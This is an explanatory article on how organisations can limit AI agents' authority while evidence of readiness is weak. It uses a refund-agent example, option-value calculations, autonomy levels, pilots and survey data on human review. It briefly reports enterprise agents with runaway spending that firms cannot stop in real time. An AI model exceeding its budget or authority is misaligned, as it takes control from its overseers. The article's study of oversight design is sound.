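# Conservative limits on automated systems when the evidence of readiness is weak

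## What is a conservative default, and when does it apply?

A conservative default is a rule for deciding how much an automated system may do before anyone knows how well it works. When the evidence is unclear, the system gets less authority, fewer kinds of task or a longer trial. Organisations now face this decision most often with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending an email or moving money. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies recommend one version of the rule in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency until methods for evaluating agents mature.

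### A shop considers a refund agent

Suppose a shop is thinking of letting an AI agent issue refunds. The agent would save $4 of staff time per case, but a wrong refund costs the shop $200. A clerk can check a case by hand for $3. The shop has never recorded how often its clerks made mistakes when handling refunds.

With these figures, the decision depends on small differences in the error rate. An agent working alone saves $4 a case but loses an average of 200p dollars a case, where p is the share of cases in which it pays a wrong refund. Compared with clerks who never make mistakes, it saves money only if p is below 2%. If a clerk checks every case and catches every mistake, the shop saves $1 a case whatever p is, so checking every case is better than checking none when p is above 1.5%. A good demonstration in a meeting room is not enough to distinguish an agent that errs in 1% of cases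 from one that errs in 3%.

But the clerks also make mistakes, and their error rate is part of the *baseline*, which is how well, and at what cost, people did the work before the system came in. If q is the clerks' rate of wrong refunds, the agent's gain per case is 4 − 200(p − q) dollars. An agent that errs in 4% of cases therefore saves the shop $2 a case if the clerks err in 3%, but loses $3 a case if they err in 0.5%. The comparison also has to be like for like. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, asks that people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The clerks' record on disputed luxury orders would be a poor baseline for an agent that handles only late parcels.

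The shop can limit the agent in two ways that are easily confused. *Task scope* is the set of jobs, customers, tools and sums of money the agent may handle, such as late parcels worth under $50 from domestic customers. The *autonomy ceiling* is the most the agent may do without a person's approval, however able it is. An agent's scope could include every refund while its ceiling only lets it draft recommendations. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. In their terms, agency depends on what an agent has the tools to do, and autonomy is the extent to which its designers built it to run without a user's involvement. They give the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, which has little agency but a good deal of autonomy.

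The agent must not be able to raise its own ceiling. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the agent to a new employee, who starts with supervised or reversible duties and gets more after sustained good work. The agent may ask for broader authority, and its record may count in its favour, but it does not decide whether the record is good enough. A ceiling is useful even for an agent with an excellent record. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), evidence bears on whether the agent will mishandle its authority, and the ceiling limits what it could do if that evidence is wrong. A shop that allows 100 unapproved refunds a day, of up to $200 each, can lose at most $20,000 a day on them, regardless of the agent's test results.

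*Readiness evidence* is any information that helps the shop judge whether it can trust the agent with refunds, such as test results, trial records and operating data. One low-risk source is *shadow mode*, in which the agent receives real requests and records what it would do while the clerks decide as before. None of its outputs reach a customer, so the agent cannot pay a wrong refund, but the shop also cannot learn how customers would react to it. The shop can learn that from a *pilot*, which is a limited, monitored period of real use meant to produce evidence for a later decision, such as three months of late-parcel refunds in one region.

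Once the agent acts on live cases, people can check its actions before or after they take effect. Under *prior approval*, a person must accept each action before it takes effect. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a mechanism in which the model can propose an action, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. Under *retrospective review*, a person checks all actions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. Reviewing one refund in ten costs the shop 30 cents a case instead of $3, but the clerk checks a refund only after the money has gone out. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, moves people from prior approval to retrospective review as the evidence builds up. At its lowest level a person applies every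 change by hand, and three levels higher the person only audits samples.

Raising the autonomy ceiling for one kind of task is *promotion*, and lowering it is *demotion*. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) keeps a separate autonomy level for each skill, so an agent might settle late-parcel refunds alone while still only observing disputes over damaged goods. Most promotions require both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision. The system demotes a skill when quality drops, without waiting for human approval.

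### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the refund shop.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; the user plans and decides | Looks up an order and drafts a reply when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any point | Gathers the documents while the clerk talks to the customer |
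| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on expertise and preferences | Works through the case and asks the clerk how to treat an unusual claim |
| 4 | Approver | Turns to the user only when stuck or for consequential actions | Settles cases alone, with a clerk's sign-off on refunds over $100 |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | Settles every case while a manager watches the log |

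How much a person approves at the fourth level depends on which actions the shop counts as consequential, so the level can involve less prior approval than its name suggests. A shop that lists every refund and a shop that lists only those over $100 both have an "approver", but the second sets a much higher limit on its system's autonomy.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very able agent has a low level if its designers make it consult the user before each action, and a weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. So when the model improves, the shop's ceiling stays the same until someone raises it. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside body could set an autonomy ceiling by certifying the maximum level for a given agent in a given environment, with a new certificate whenever either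 changes.

Autonomy is not entirely separate from capability. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by finding the least user involvement with which an agent still passes a set accuracy threshold, and that minimum depends on how good the agent is. Capability therefore seems to cap the level a shop can sensibly choose, while leaving every lower level open. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer an alternative scale of six levels, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. They define autonomy as a capacity to act without outside direction, and separately rate how much the agent can affect its surroundings. The scale based on user roles is more practical for setting limits, because a shop can set the role its clerks play but not its agent's capacity to act without direction.

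Whichever scale an organization picks, higher levels call for better evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) makes this a design requirement, with more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level, though this helps only if the tests are informative.

### Four ways the evidence can be unclear

The economist Daniel Ellsberg supplied the standard vocabulary for weak evidence in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He used "ambiguity" for a quality of information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". He pointed out that ambiguity can stay high even when information is plentiful, if people doubt its relevance or if it conflicts. The refund shop could face four kinds of ambiguity: too few cases, tests unlike real use, conflicting results, and no baseline. Collecting more data of the same kind reliably fixes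 only the shortage of cases.

If the agent has handled twenty refunds in a pilot and got them all right, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 14%. This figure is called the *upper confidence bound*. An agent with that error rate would lose the shop an average of $28 per case in wrong refunds, yet it would still handle twenty cases without an error about one time in twenty. Several hundred more cases from the same pilot would lower the bound considerably.

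Collecting more data does not fix a test that is unlike real use. Developers often test customer-service agents on customers simulated by another language model, because testing with real people is slow and expensive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied this practice using the retail tasks of τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent changes orders and handles returns. They changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

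Then they gave 18 of the tasks to real people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated customers, it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with them 39.0% of the time. Part of this gap may be luck, since an agent can fail a task five times and still be able to do it. The differences among real customers are harder to explain by luck. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the scores are no guide to agents on sale today, and newer models may also play customers better. But if a shop ran ten thousand more simulated conversations, it would mainly get a very precise measure of how its agent does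 with simulated customers. The scoring can also be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which made a similar comparison, notes that later audits found problems with the tasks and scoring in the version of τ-bench it used.

Results can also conflict. The pilot might show wrong refunds in 1% of cases in March and 6% in April. If both months had few cases, the difference may be noise, and more months of data will show whether it is. If both had thousands, adding more months will only produce an average that describes neither, so the shop has to find out what changed, perhaps a model update or a run of gift-card orders. Medical reviewers have a procedure for this in GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) tells them to check whether a hypothesis they held in advance explains the conflict. If a difference between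 subgroups proves credible, they summarise and rate the evidence for each subgroup separately. The shop might likewise end up with separate error rates and ceilings for gift cards and for everything else.

GRADE also has terms for some other weaknesses in evidence. The Italian paediatric *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, for instance, mark evidence down for "imprecision" when samples are small, and check for "indirectness", a mismatch between the patients, comparators or outcomes in the studies and those in question.

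The refund shop has no data on its comparator, q. Auditing a million of the agent's refunds would determine p to several decimal places but leave q unknown. To estimate q, someone has to audit a sample of refunds that the clerks decided, either from old files or while the agent runs in shadow mode.

A conservative default applies when sensible people could read the evidence either way and the shop still has to set some limit. It isn't needed when the evidence is clear. If an audit of 2,000 refunds finds 160 wrong ones and the clerks rarely make mistakes, the shop is losing about $12 a case and should switch the agent off. If the audit finds two wrong ones and the clerks do worse, the agent can work alone.

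### "Safe mode" and other names

"Safe-mode bias" is another label for this leaning, though not an established one. The name comes from spacecraft, which respond to a detected fault by suspending everything except essentials such as power and communication. NASA's Juno probe did this twice during a pass of Jupiter in April 2025 and later recovered full capability, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025). A computer's safe mode likewise loads only the core of the operating system, so that someone can find the fault.

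The comparison is loose, because a spacecraft enters safe mode after it detects something wrong, whereas a conservative default applies when there is little evidence either way. But caution has a downside in both cases. The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA Jupiter probe's software enters 'safe mode' just before flyby* reported that safe mode kept Juno from gathering any data during a close flyby in October 2016.

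Researchers and agencies study the idea under other names. "Graduated autonomy" appears both in *The Digital Apprentice* and in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which also recommends "phased deployment", elsewhere known as staged rollout. Others write of earned autonomy or earned authority; *Soei* describes autonomy as "something an agent earns and can lose". "Precaution" is an older and broader term from debates about regulation. The joint guidance also recommends agents that are "fail-safe by default". This is slightly different, because a fail-safe agent stops and calls a person when a particular case is uncertain, while a conservative default responds to the organisation's uncertainty about the agent.

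"Bias" here means a deliberate lean under uncertainty, not a mistake. The shop adopts it because a wrong refund costs far more than a missed saving. The lean can still be too strong. Ellsberg described a conservative chooser who works out the best estimate for each option, then the most pessimistic estimate that still looks reasonable, and gives the pessimistic one some weight. He wrote that giving it all the weight would ignore the probability judgements that do have evidence behind them. A shop that did so would still have a clerk approve every refund after 5,000 without an error, having spent $15,000 on those checks.

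Caution can result from inertia rather than a decision. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) lists status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, among the barriers that keep people from starting to use AI. From outside, a shop that never got round to trying the agent looks much like one that deliberately set a tight limit. An observer can tell them apart by asking whether anyone there has written down what record the agent would need before being given more autonomy.

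## Why lean towards caution when the evidence is unclear?

The refund agent breaks even at an error rate of 2%, its $4 saving divided by the $200 cost of an error. In general, if an agent working alone saves s dollars per case and each error costs L dollars, its average gain per case is s − pL, where p is its error rate. The gain is positive only when p is below s/L. If an agent saved the same $4 per bank transfer but each error cost $2,000, its error rate would have to be below 0.2%.

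That rule compares an agent working alone with no agent at all. The shop's stricter threshold of 1.5% comes from weighing the agent's errors against the cost of a clerk's checks, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) generalizes that comparison. If h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and c is the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review every action when h is above c and none when h is below c.

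Reviewing only some actions can be cheapest when errors spread, for example when the agent relies on its own mistaken notes in later cases. The survey's formula for the harm per unreviewed action is then h(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions left unreviewed and β is how strongly errors spread. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. If the refund agent errs in 1% of cases, h is $2, and the shop should leave half its refunds unreviewed when β is 0.5. If h is above c, it should review them all.

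For a shop that is indifferent to risk, uncertainty about p is a reason for caution only if the shop can learn more and act on what it learns. The thresholds alone do not provide such a reason. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent errs in 1% of cases and a 30% chance that it errs in 4%. The average is 1.9%, just under break-even. Only this average matters, because the gain per case falls in a straight line as p rises. Using the agent is therefore worth 20 cents a case, the same as using one known to err in 1.9% of cases. If the shop had to choose once and for all between full autonomy and no agent, it should choose autonomy, despite a 30% chance of losing $4 a case.

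### The value of deciding later

Economists first worked out this case for caution in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can preserve or develop a site, cannot reverse development, and does not yet know what either choice will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if indifferent to risk. This calculation omits *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

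Fisher (1997) gives the formula for option value in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let A and B be the uncertain future values of developing and preserving. A planner who will learn those values before choosing can expect E[max(A, B)], the average of whichever turns out better, while one who has to choose on today's information can expect only max(E[A], E[B]), the higher of the two averages. The difference is the option value, which can't be negative because the informed planner could always ignore what they learned and make the same choice as the other planner.

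Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Their standard example is a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now, and from next year they will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the income from a factory built today is worth $2,200 on average, a gain of $600. A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price has risen. It then gains $1,700 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth $773 today. Waiting is worth $173 more than building at once, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

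Fisher proves that the land and factory models are equivalent. In both, the right to postpone a decision and the information the decision maker will receive have value only in combination.

This argument is weaker than a rule against irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original 1974 paper's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual. If the immediate benefits are large enough, the planner should go ahead. The general result also applies to all-or-nothing choices, but when a planner can commit by degrees, more uncertainty and more learning do not always favour a smaller first step.

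### Four policies for 10,000 refunds

The refund shop can make the same calculation. Suppose it expects 10,000 cases and the chances are still 70% and 30%. Suppose also that 500 cases are enough to show which kind of agent it has. This is close to true, since an agent that errs in 1% of cases would make about 5 errors in 500, and one that errs in 4% would make about 20. Assume that reviewers catch every error, though real ones miss some. Assume too that clerks handling refunds by hand make no mistakes, so going back to them counts as a gain of zero.

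An unreviewed case then earns 4 − 200 × 0.01 = $2 if the agent is good, and 4 − 200 × 0.04 = −$4 if it is bad. A reviewed case earns 4 − 3 = $1 either way.

*Permanent autonomy* earns an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = $0.20 per case. Over 10,000 cases, that is $2,000.

*Permanent approval* earns $1 on each of the 10,000 cases, or $10,000.

*Try and withdraw* lets the agent work alone for 500 cases and switches it off if it proves bad. The trial earns an average of 500 × $0.20 = $100. The remaining 9,500 cases earn 9,500 × $2 = $19,000 if the agent is good and nothing if it is bad, which averages 0.7 × $19,000 = $13,300. The average total is $13,400.

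Under *Approved pilot*, clerks approve the first 500 cases, which together earn $500. The shop then gives a good agent autonomy and switches off a bad one, which again earns $13,300 on average, for a total of $13,800.

| Policy | First 500 cases | Other 9,500 cases | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent autonomy | $100 | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Permanent approval | $500 | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| Try and withdraw | $100 | $13,300 | $13,400 |
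| Approved pilot | $500 | $13,300 | $13,800 |

The short pilot beats both permanent policies, and most of its advantage over permanent autonomy comes from being able to stop. The try-and-withdraw policy starts the same way as permanent autonomy, but being able to switch off a bad agent after 500 cases is worth $11,400. Having clerks approve the pilot cases adds only $400. A shop gives up the $11,400 if it dismisses its clerks the day the agent starts, or signs a contract that commits it to a minimum number of automated cases.

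The two policies that learn would earn more if the shop put a bad agent under prior approval instead of switching it off. The remaining 9,500 cases would then earn $9,500 if the agent is bad, which adds 0.3 × $9,500 = $2,850 to each policy's expected earnings. The approved pilot would earn $16,650, or $6,650 more than permanent approval. This $6,650 is the option value in Fisher's formula, because the two policies differ only in whether they use the results of the first 500 cases.

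The approved pilot's lead over try and withdraw is less secure than its lead over permanent autonomy. The shop would have to be about 99% sure that its agent was good before permanent autonomy beat the approved pilot. Try and withdraw beats the approved pilot once the shop is more than 83% sure, because an unreviewed trial case then earns more than $1 on average. Try and withdraw would also beat it if setting up an approval queue cost more than $400.

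However, the calculation assumes that the shop can discover wrong refunds for free during an unreviewed trial. If clerks had to audit all 500 cases afterwards at $3 each, the try-and-withdraw option would earn $1,500 less.

Lasting harm widens the gap much more. Suppose a bad agent left alone for 500 cases has a one in ten chance of causing the payment processor to close the shop's account, which would cost $200,000 and could not be reversed by switching the agent off. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $6,000. Try and withdraw falls to $7,400, and the approved pilot stays at $13,800.

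The shop also gains nothing by continuing the pilot once it has the answer it needs. A pilot of 5,000 approved cases would earn $5,000, followed by an average of 0.7 × 5,000 × 2 = $7,000, for a total of $12,000. The extra 4,500 approvals would cost the shop $1,800.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A shop that grants autonomy in steps has to make this decision repeatedly. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an organisation in that position. At each step, the organisation receives one recommendation from an AI system and another from its established process, and it acts on a weighted mix of the two. The weight on the AI's recommendation, α, runs from 0 to 1 and represents the AI's authority. A weighted mix suits investment portfolios, Dixon's test case, better than single refunds, which a shop either pays or doesn't.

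The model measures doubt as Belief-at-Risk, which equals H × (1 + D) × C. H is high when the organisation divides its belief evenly among several possible states of the world, D is high when its beliefs have just changed sharply, and C is the loss it expects. For each level of authority it considers, the organisation subtracts a penalty proportional to α times Belief-at-Risk.

Dixon proves that the best level of authority never rises as Belief-at-Risk rises, with everything else held fixed. A higher level of authority carries a larger penalty than a lower one, and the difference between the penalties grows with Belief-at-Risk, so the higher level can only become less attractive. Dixon also proves that the best level never falls when the evidence improves, though it may stay the same if the improvement is too small to justify a promotion. Under another theorem, an AI system that merely reports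 more confidence should keep the same authority if nothing else changes.

Most of these results follow from the assumptions. The objective includes a penalty for granting authority under doubt, and the companion theorem defines "improving" evidence as evidence that makes higher authority more valuable relative to lower authority. The theorems therefore show that a cautious organisation can follow a consistent rule, but not why it should be cautious. Belief-at-Risk also falls to zero when the organisation is certain of a disaster, because H is then zero, so a separate penalty for operational risk has to cover dangers the organisation already knows about.

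The theorem about doubt also assumes that the future benefits of granting authority do not grow with doubt by enough to cancel the penalty. Pilots can violate this assumption, because an organisation in doubt often has the most to learn from a trial. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that people can get without developing a site, such as through biological research on its plants, and information that only development can produce, such as whether an offshore structure holds oil. The prospect of getting the first kind is a reason to wait, but needing the second is a reason to develop a little.

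The refund shop faces both situations. It can learn the agent's error rate on ordinary cases from shadow mode or from approved refunds, without giving the agent any authority. To learn whether fraudsters will seek out an unsupervised agent, it may have to let the agent issue a few small refunds unsupervised.

Dixon's simulations show both the losses that caution can prevent and the gains it can give up. In 500 simulated runs with an AI system that became unreliable, the portfolio shrank by an average of 2.5% a year with the AI in full control and grew by 5.6% under the adaptive policy. The established process alone would have earned 5.3%, so the policy mainly prevented losses. When the AI was excellent, the adaptive policy earned 6.1% a year, compared with 8.9% for the AI alone.

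In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that one error makes the next more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then be misled again by the results. In an exploratory analysis of logs from coding agents, they found that a record of recent incidents improved predictions of later ones. They then trained a policy in simulation to pass control between a person and an AI. The simulation assumed that the person's checking made one error less likely to lead to another. Under that assumption, the policy gave control to the person after a cluster of incidents and returned it to the AI as the danger faded.

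The amount of human control depended heavily on the inputs. In runs that began with the AI in charge, people held control 0.9% of the time when the tendency of errors to trigger further errors was set to half its baseline strength, and 73.6% of the time when it was set to one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human share of control from 76.0% to 13.7%.

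Yan and colleagues also varied the fee for each handover. When the fee was higher, control tended to stay with whoever had it first, whether the person or the AI. An organisation should therefore choose an agent's starting level of authority more carefully when changing it later is expensive.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against precaution as a general rule. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he criticizes the strong form of the principle, which demands strict controls on any activity that might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all" because doing nothing also carries risks, so it forbids both action and inaction.

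Caution can also cause harm, and medicines are the clearest example. A regulator that demands long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Controls can also push people towards a different danger. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and leave people to dig private wells, whose water could be worse.

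Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses from a change more keenly than the benefits they miss by not changing. A manager in the refund shop may make the same mistake. A wrong refund by the new agent looks like damage the manager caused by introducing the agent, while the clerks' wrong refunds seem like a normal part of the business.

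Sunstein's objection can be answered by counting the harms of both action and inaction. Weak versions of the precautionary principle already do this, and Sunstein accepts them. For example, he approves of the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which bases precautionary measures on the potential benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. For the refund shop, this means including the clerks' error rate, q, in the gain from autonomy, 4 − 200(p − q). A conservative default that leaves out q is open to Sunstein's objection.

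*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) later set out a version of precaution much closer to the option-value argument. Under its "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", people would pay a premium to keep things as they are and their choices open while they gather information. The shop pays such a premium in the approved pilot. If the agent turns out to be good, the shop will have earned $1 instead of $2 on each of 500 cases, giving up $500 to find out safely.

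Some defenders of precaution would reject pricing errors in dollars at all. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) defends the principle against the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued that it conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. One of Peterson's premises is that some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly offset worse odds among ordinary outcomes. Boyer-Kassem replies that precaution treats catastrophes as a different kind of outcome, which people cannot trade against ordinary gains in this way.

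A refund shop doesn't need this argument, because all its losses are money. The argument matters more for an agent whose errors could kill someone, since the break-even rule can't be applied until someone puts a figure on L. But it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection. If delay could also kill people, both choices risk catastrophe, and the organisation still has to compare how likely each catastrophe is.

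### When the case for caution fails

Caution brings little benefit when the shop can cheaply reverse the agent's actions. Suppose the shop can recover most wrong refunds, so an error costs $20 instead of $200. The break-even error rate rises to 20%, far above both 1% and 4%. Permanent autonomy would now earn 10,000 × (4 − 20 × 0.019) = $36,200, compared with $10,000 for permanent approval. If the error rate can only be 1% or 4%, a pilot could not change the decision, and its 500 approved cases would cost the shop $1,310.

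The case for caution also fails when the existing arrangement is more dangerous. If the clerks pay wrong refunds in 5% of cases, even the bad agent, at 4%, improves on them by 4 − 200 × (0.04 − 0.05) = $6 a case. Keeping the agent switched off for another year of study would then be reckless. The shop could start using it at once without giving it full autonomy by having clerks approve its refunds, provided that clerks who make so many mistakes themselves can catch the agent's.

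The shop may also learn nothing from a pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies choosing whether to deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait, values a pilot only for its effect on the later decision. In that model, a company that waits can benefit from better AI systems but learns nothing about using them in its own business. A company that runs a pilot pays a limited cost to learn this before it commits. If nobody at the refund shop records the agent's errors, or the manager has already promised to launch whatever happens, the shop pays for the pilot but learns nothing it can use. Five hundred approved cases followed by autonomy regardless of the result would earn $500 + $1,900 = $2,400, barely more than permanent autonomy from the start.

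Even an informative pilot can cost too much. Fisher and Hanemann point out that nobody should pay more for information than its expected value. If the shop would respond to a bad agent by requiring prior approval, what it learns from its 500 cases is worth $6,650. If the pilot also needed $8,000 of new error-tracking software, the shop would do better to skip the pilot and have clerks approve every refund.

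## Which limit should be lowered first?

Besides having clerks approve every refund, the shop could cap the size of refunds or let the agent handle only late parcels. Each limit prevents a different kind of harm, provides different evidence, and leaves the clerks with different work.

| Limit | Harm it limits | Evidence the shop can still gather | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Any error the clerk notices | The agent's proposals on every kind of case, and how often clerks reject them | A decision on every action |
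| Cap on steps or running time | Endless loops, and errors that build on each other | Full results on short jobs, partial results on long ones | Jobs that hit the cap |
| Cap on money | The size of each loss, or of a day's losses | Full results on cases under the cap | Cases above the cap |
| Read-only access | Wrong changes to orders and accounts, but not bad advice or leaked data | The quality of the agent's findings, but not the effects of acting on them alone | Every action |
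| Reversible actions only | Lasting harm | Real outcomes, including how often people undo them | Spotting errors in time, and all irreversible actions |
| Fewer task types | Errors on the excluded tasks | Many results on the remaining tasks, none on the others | The excluded tasks |
| Fewer users | The number of people an error can reach | Results for those users, who may differ from the rest | Serving everyone else |
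| Shadow mode | All direct harm from the agent's outputs | What the agent would have done, but not how customers would react | All the original work, plus the comparison |
| Small share of traffic | The total harm before someone notices a fault | Real outcomes, with the remaining traffic as a comparison | The remaining traffic, and close monitoring |

For the refund shop, the cap on money is probably the best limit to tighten first, because it reduces the cost of an error. A $50 cap would cut the most a wrong refund can cost from $200 to $50 and raise the break-even error rate from 2% to 8%. An agent that errs in 4% of cases would then earn the shop $2 a case working alone, so the shop could start with fairly weak evidence. It would also need a daily cap, since a fraudster who finds a weakness can claim $50 many times.

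Firms also do not always control how much their agents spend. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. A budget gives little protection if the firm learns of an overrun only when it is billed.

A cap on steps would protect the shop less, because an agent can pay a wrong refund in a single step. Step and time caps suit longer jobs in which one error leads to another, such as the coding work that Yan and colleagues studied.

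Prior approval covers a wider range of errors but takes a lot of labour. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026), people verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions at the large organisations surveyed by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Some of those checks may have been made after an action took effect.

Limits also differ in how much evidence a system can produce while working under them. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for systems that help run online services. In their scheme, a user study or shadow trial can show that people use a system, but only a controlled comparison in live use can show that outcomes improve. Of the 22 systems built on language models that they audited, 14 only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything,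 and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in live use.

### Narrow scope or low autonomy?

Narrowing an agent's task scope and lowering its autonomy ceiling both reduce risk, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose the shop can check 500 cases. Under one plan, the agent settles 500 late-parcel refunds alone and clerks audit them all afterwards. If the clerks find no errors, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.6%. Checking every case pays for itself only when the error rate is above 1.5%, so the bound is well below that threshold.

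Under the other plan, the agent handles ten kinds of refund, 50 of each, and a clerk approves every one. If the clerks find no errors here either, the bound for each kind is 5.8%. The 500 cases together still give a bound of 0.6%, but only for an equal mix of the ten kinds. An agent that got one gift-card refund in twenty wrong, and made no other errors, would have about an 8% chance of completing this trial without an error.

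The two trials also measure different things. Under approval, the clerks' rejections reveal only the errors they notice. Letting the agent act alone also shows how customers and fraudsters respond to it, but at a 4% error rate, wrong refunds in 500 cases would cost the shop $4,000, or at most $1,000 with a $50 cap. The shop would also need to audit the refunds properly, because customers rarely complain about refunds they should not have received.

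The broad trial does have the advantage of showing which of the ten kinds of refund are common and where clerks reject the most proposals. The shop can learn little about damaged goods from results on late parcels. A sensible order is to run the agent broadly for a short time in shadow mode or under approval, pick a common task with few rejections and errors that cost the shop little, and then let the agent do only that task without approval.

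If a single error could do lasting harm, the organisation should lower the autonomy ceiling first, however narrow the task. It can lower the ceiling separately for each action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) describes a hospital discharge agent that may read charts and compare medication lists alone. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them, and it may never sign a discharge order. The agent is a worked example that has not yet been tested.

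### What deployed agents may do

In practice, organisations combine these limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interview-based case studies between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agents followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in an isolated test environment. Another gave its agent read-only access, so it could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live service. Some teams released agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less damage and experts are nearby. Employees were the main users of 52% of the deployed systems in the survey.

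Sixty-eight percent of deployed agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. This figure comes from 60 answers, so the sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. Respondents reported how many steps their system could run "until user input is required", which is not necessarily an imposed limit. An agent that looks up an order in six steps, answers, and waits for the next question would count, even if nobody had capped its steps. The next survey question listed preset limits as one possible reason for stopping, alongside the complexity of the problem and unpredictable planning.

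Some of the 68% probably reflects caution. In the interviews, teams described setting step limits intentionally. The full survey also included prototypes and research systems, and its agents could run for more steps than the deployed ones.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. This figure comes from a question about which methods gave people confidence in a system's output. Respondents could choose several, and 23 of the 31 who answered used some kind of human check, such as expert review or deliberate attempts to break the system. The figure doesn't show that a person approved each action. Only 39% had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, so most lacked the kind of baseline that the refund shop needs.

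The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Did firms become more cautious in August 2026?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked firms more directly about removing human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares its July and August surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. The share of firms that either allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards this within a year fell from 75% to 56%. Only 32% already allowed such changes in August, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval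 for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at firms with no autonomous agents. The 56% is therefore based on about 118 people, with a sampling error of about 9 points either way. If the July group was of similar size, a fall of 19 points is too large for random sampling alone to explain. But neither sample was random, because readers and panel members chose to take part. Each month also had a separate group of respondents.

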